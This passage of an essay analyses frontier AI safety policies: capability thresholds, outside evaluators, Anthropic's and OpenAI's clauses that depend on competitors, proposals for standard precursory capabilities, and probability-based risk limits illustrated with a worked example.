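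The pressure he describes also occurs in law. In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house could carry the death penalty, and juries sometimes valued stolen goods at 39 shillings to spare the thief. The severe penalty made the valuation less reliable. An AI company has an even stronger reason to understate a model's abilities, because it would bear the penalty itself.

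But a threshold with no serious consequences protects nobody, even if a company honestly reports crossing it. The old commitment was meant for when safety became expensive, so expense alone is a weak reason to drop it. Karnofsky replies that companies would probably abandon such a promise at that point, and that public goals can still motivate staff through embarrassment and performance reviews. He thinks achievable goals work better, much as a runner may go faster when trying to beat a personal best than the world record. He accepts that the new goals may prove less powerful than the old commitment.

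English courts could have got more honest valuations by reducing the penalty or by bringing in an independent valuer. Anthropic took the first approach, but a company could instead keep a burdensome duty and let someone else decide whether it applies.

### Outside evaluators without a common scale

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that outside evaluators would work inside the company, and OpenAI promised the same. Later that month, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that includes external audits. These commitments do not appear to include a shared tier.

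Without shared definitions of the thresholds, even independent evaluators could reach results that nobody can compare. METR's staff judged Anthropic's progress by Anthropic's own definition of dramatic acceleration, and evaluators at OpenAI would presumably use OpenAI's stricter one. The same pace of research could then cross the threshold at one company and not at the other.

In OpenAI's account of its safety reviews in November 2026, its own staff still make the main decisions. An internal advisory group may review those decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want outsiders to play a larger part. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are good enough. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges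 to set global rules* quotes OpenAI's call for international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence" and common baselines for safeguards. Evaluators who agreed on the quality of the evidence could still use different thresholds, so the standard would have to cover thresholds as well.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic retained some of its promises to delay. An appendix to its policy describes three situations in which competitors' behaviour affects what the company will do. "Highly capable" models are those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

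| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong arguments for safety | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay as needed |
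| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these promises requires a delay in a close race with even one careless company. If three of four leading developers were careful and the fourth was not, the second promise would lapse, because it applies only when all competitors have strong protections. If every careful company had made the same promise, the careless one would release them all from it.

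The clause could also work in the other direction. If all four companies were careful and could see that the others were, each would have to keep up its protections. This resembles the "tit for tat" that Sugden considers a kind of convention, and it depends just as much on companies being able to observe one another. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies.

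*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) describes a clause that allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards if a less careful competitor releases a high-risk system. OpenAI must remain more protective than that competitor, so its minimum level of protection depends on the competitor's standard. Stelling and colleagues warn that when several developers measure risk relative to one another, standards across the industry could fall together.

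Karnofsky doubts that the race is a coordination problem. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, both sides would prefer that everyone hold back, so each may accept limits if the other does. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would use a pause to catch up. If those companies would rather race than have everyone pause, a shared threshold won't stop them without enforcement.

Companies may still slow down without a clause that requires it. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed its next model on 30 November 2026 to develop new protections, and that Amodei said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* specifies that the company postponed the start of pre-training. Amodei called the decision precautionary and said no incident or well-founded concern had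 prompted it.

The delay came almost three weeks after Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI research, so the two may be connected. But the company can lengthen or end this precaution as it sees fit, so competitors can rely on it less than on a rule with a stated trigger. The same announcement called for federal pauses on AI training, which would bind competitors as well.

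### Shared components of dangerous abilities

Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research proposes replacing each company's thresholds with a standard list of "precursory capabilities", the smaller abilities a model needs before it can do something dangerous. For an attack on a well-protected computer, the list might include finding a flaw, turning it into a working exploit, getting around the computer's other defences and moving through the network unnoticed. Companies would test for the same abilities and commit to safeguards when a model had certain ones.

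The components would be easier to test than "significant help", and a standard list would let outsiders compare companies. The list could also give earlier warning, since a model might acquire three of the four abilities well before it could carry out a whole attack. Under Pistillo's proposal, a company would also have to make a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in its planned setting.

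Pistillo accepts that experts may never agree on which components matter. The International Organization for Standardization also usually needs about three years to write a standard, and METR's time horizons would grow 512-fold in that time if they kept doubling every four months. He suggests starting with the components that experts already agree on, through a faster body such as the Frontier Model Forum, and turning the results into a formal standard later. For example, an industry consortium developed a method for testing the energy efficiency of servers that later became part of an international standard.

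A more basic difficulty is that a listed component may not be necessary. A model that can't find software flaws might still get into a network by tricking an employee into giving it a password, so its failure on that component could falsely reassure evaluators. A model might also pass a test of every component and still fail to combine them. Even with a standard list, someone would have to choose cut points for how reliably a model must perform each component.

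### Limits on the probability of harm

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Leonie Koessler and her co-authors, offers another proposal, in which companies set a maximum acceptable probability for a given harm and use that limit to help set capability thresholds. Koessler and her co-authors would still base everyday decisions mainly on capability thresholds, because risk estimates are so uncertain. They think regulators should eventually set the limits.

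Suppose a regulator decides that a model may add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people. Assume that 50 people a year seriously try to carry out such an attack, and that without the model each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The developer's filters stop nine out of ten of them from getting help. If the model doubles the chance of success for those who get past the filters, it adds

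50 × 0.1 × (1/100,000) × (2 − 1) = 1 in 20,000

to the yearly risk, which is half of what the regulator allows. The model would reach the limit at an uplift of three times, so three becomes the capability threshold. Unlike a round number chosen for convenience, this threshold follows from a stated limit and stated assumptions, and anyone who disagrees can say which of them is wrong.

The result is very sensitive to those assumptions, however.

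| Serious attempts per year | Added risk at an uplift of two | Highest uplift allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 20,000 | 3 times |
| 500 | 1 in 2,000 | 1.2 times |

Nobody knows how many people would seriously attempt an attack, and an estimate could easily be off by a factor of ten. In this example, raising the estimate tenfold would move the model from acceptable to five times over the limit. Two honest assessors could therefore use the same limit and the same laboratory results and still put the model in different tiers, though they would at least know that they disagreed about the number of attackers.

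Limiting the risk from each model does not limit the total risk from the industry. If ten companies each added a separate risk of 1 in 10,000, the total would be about 1 in 1,000. A regulator could divide one overall limit among the developers, but each new company would then reduce the others' shares.

Responsibility would be even harder to divide if all ten models offered the same help to the same people. Each company could truthfully say that withdrawing its model would change nothing, because would-be attackers could use one of the other nine. Yet the ten models together would have doubled the danger. Anthropic's policy permits arguments of this kind, which it calls marginal risk analysis. If such an argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report.
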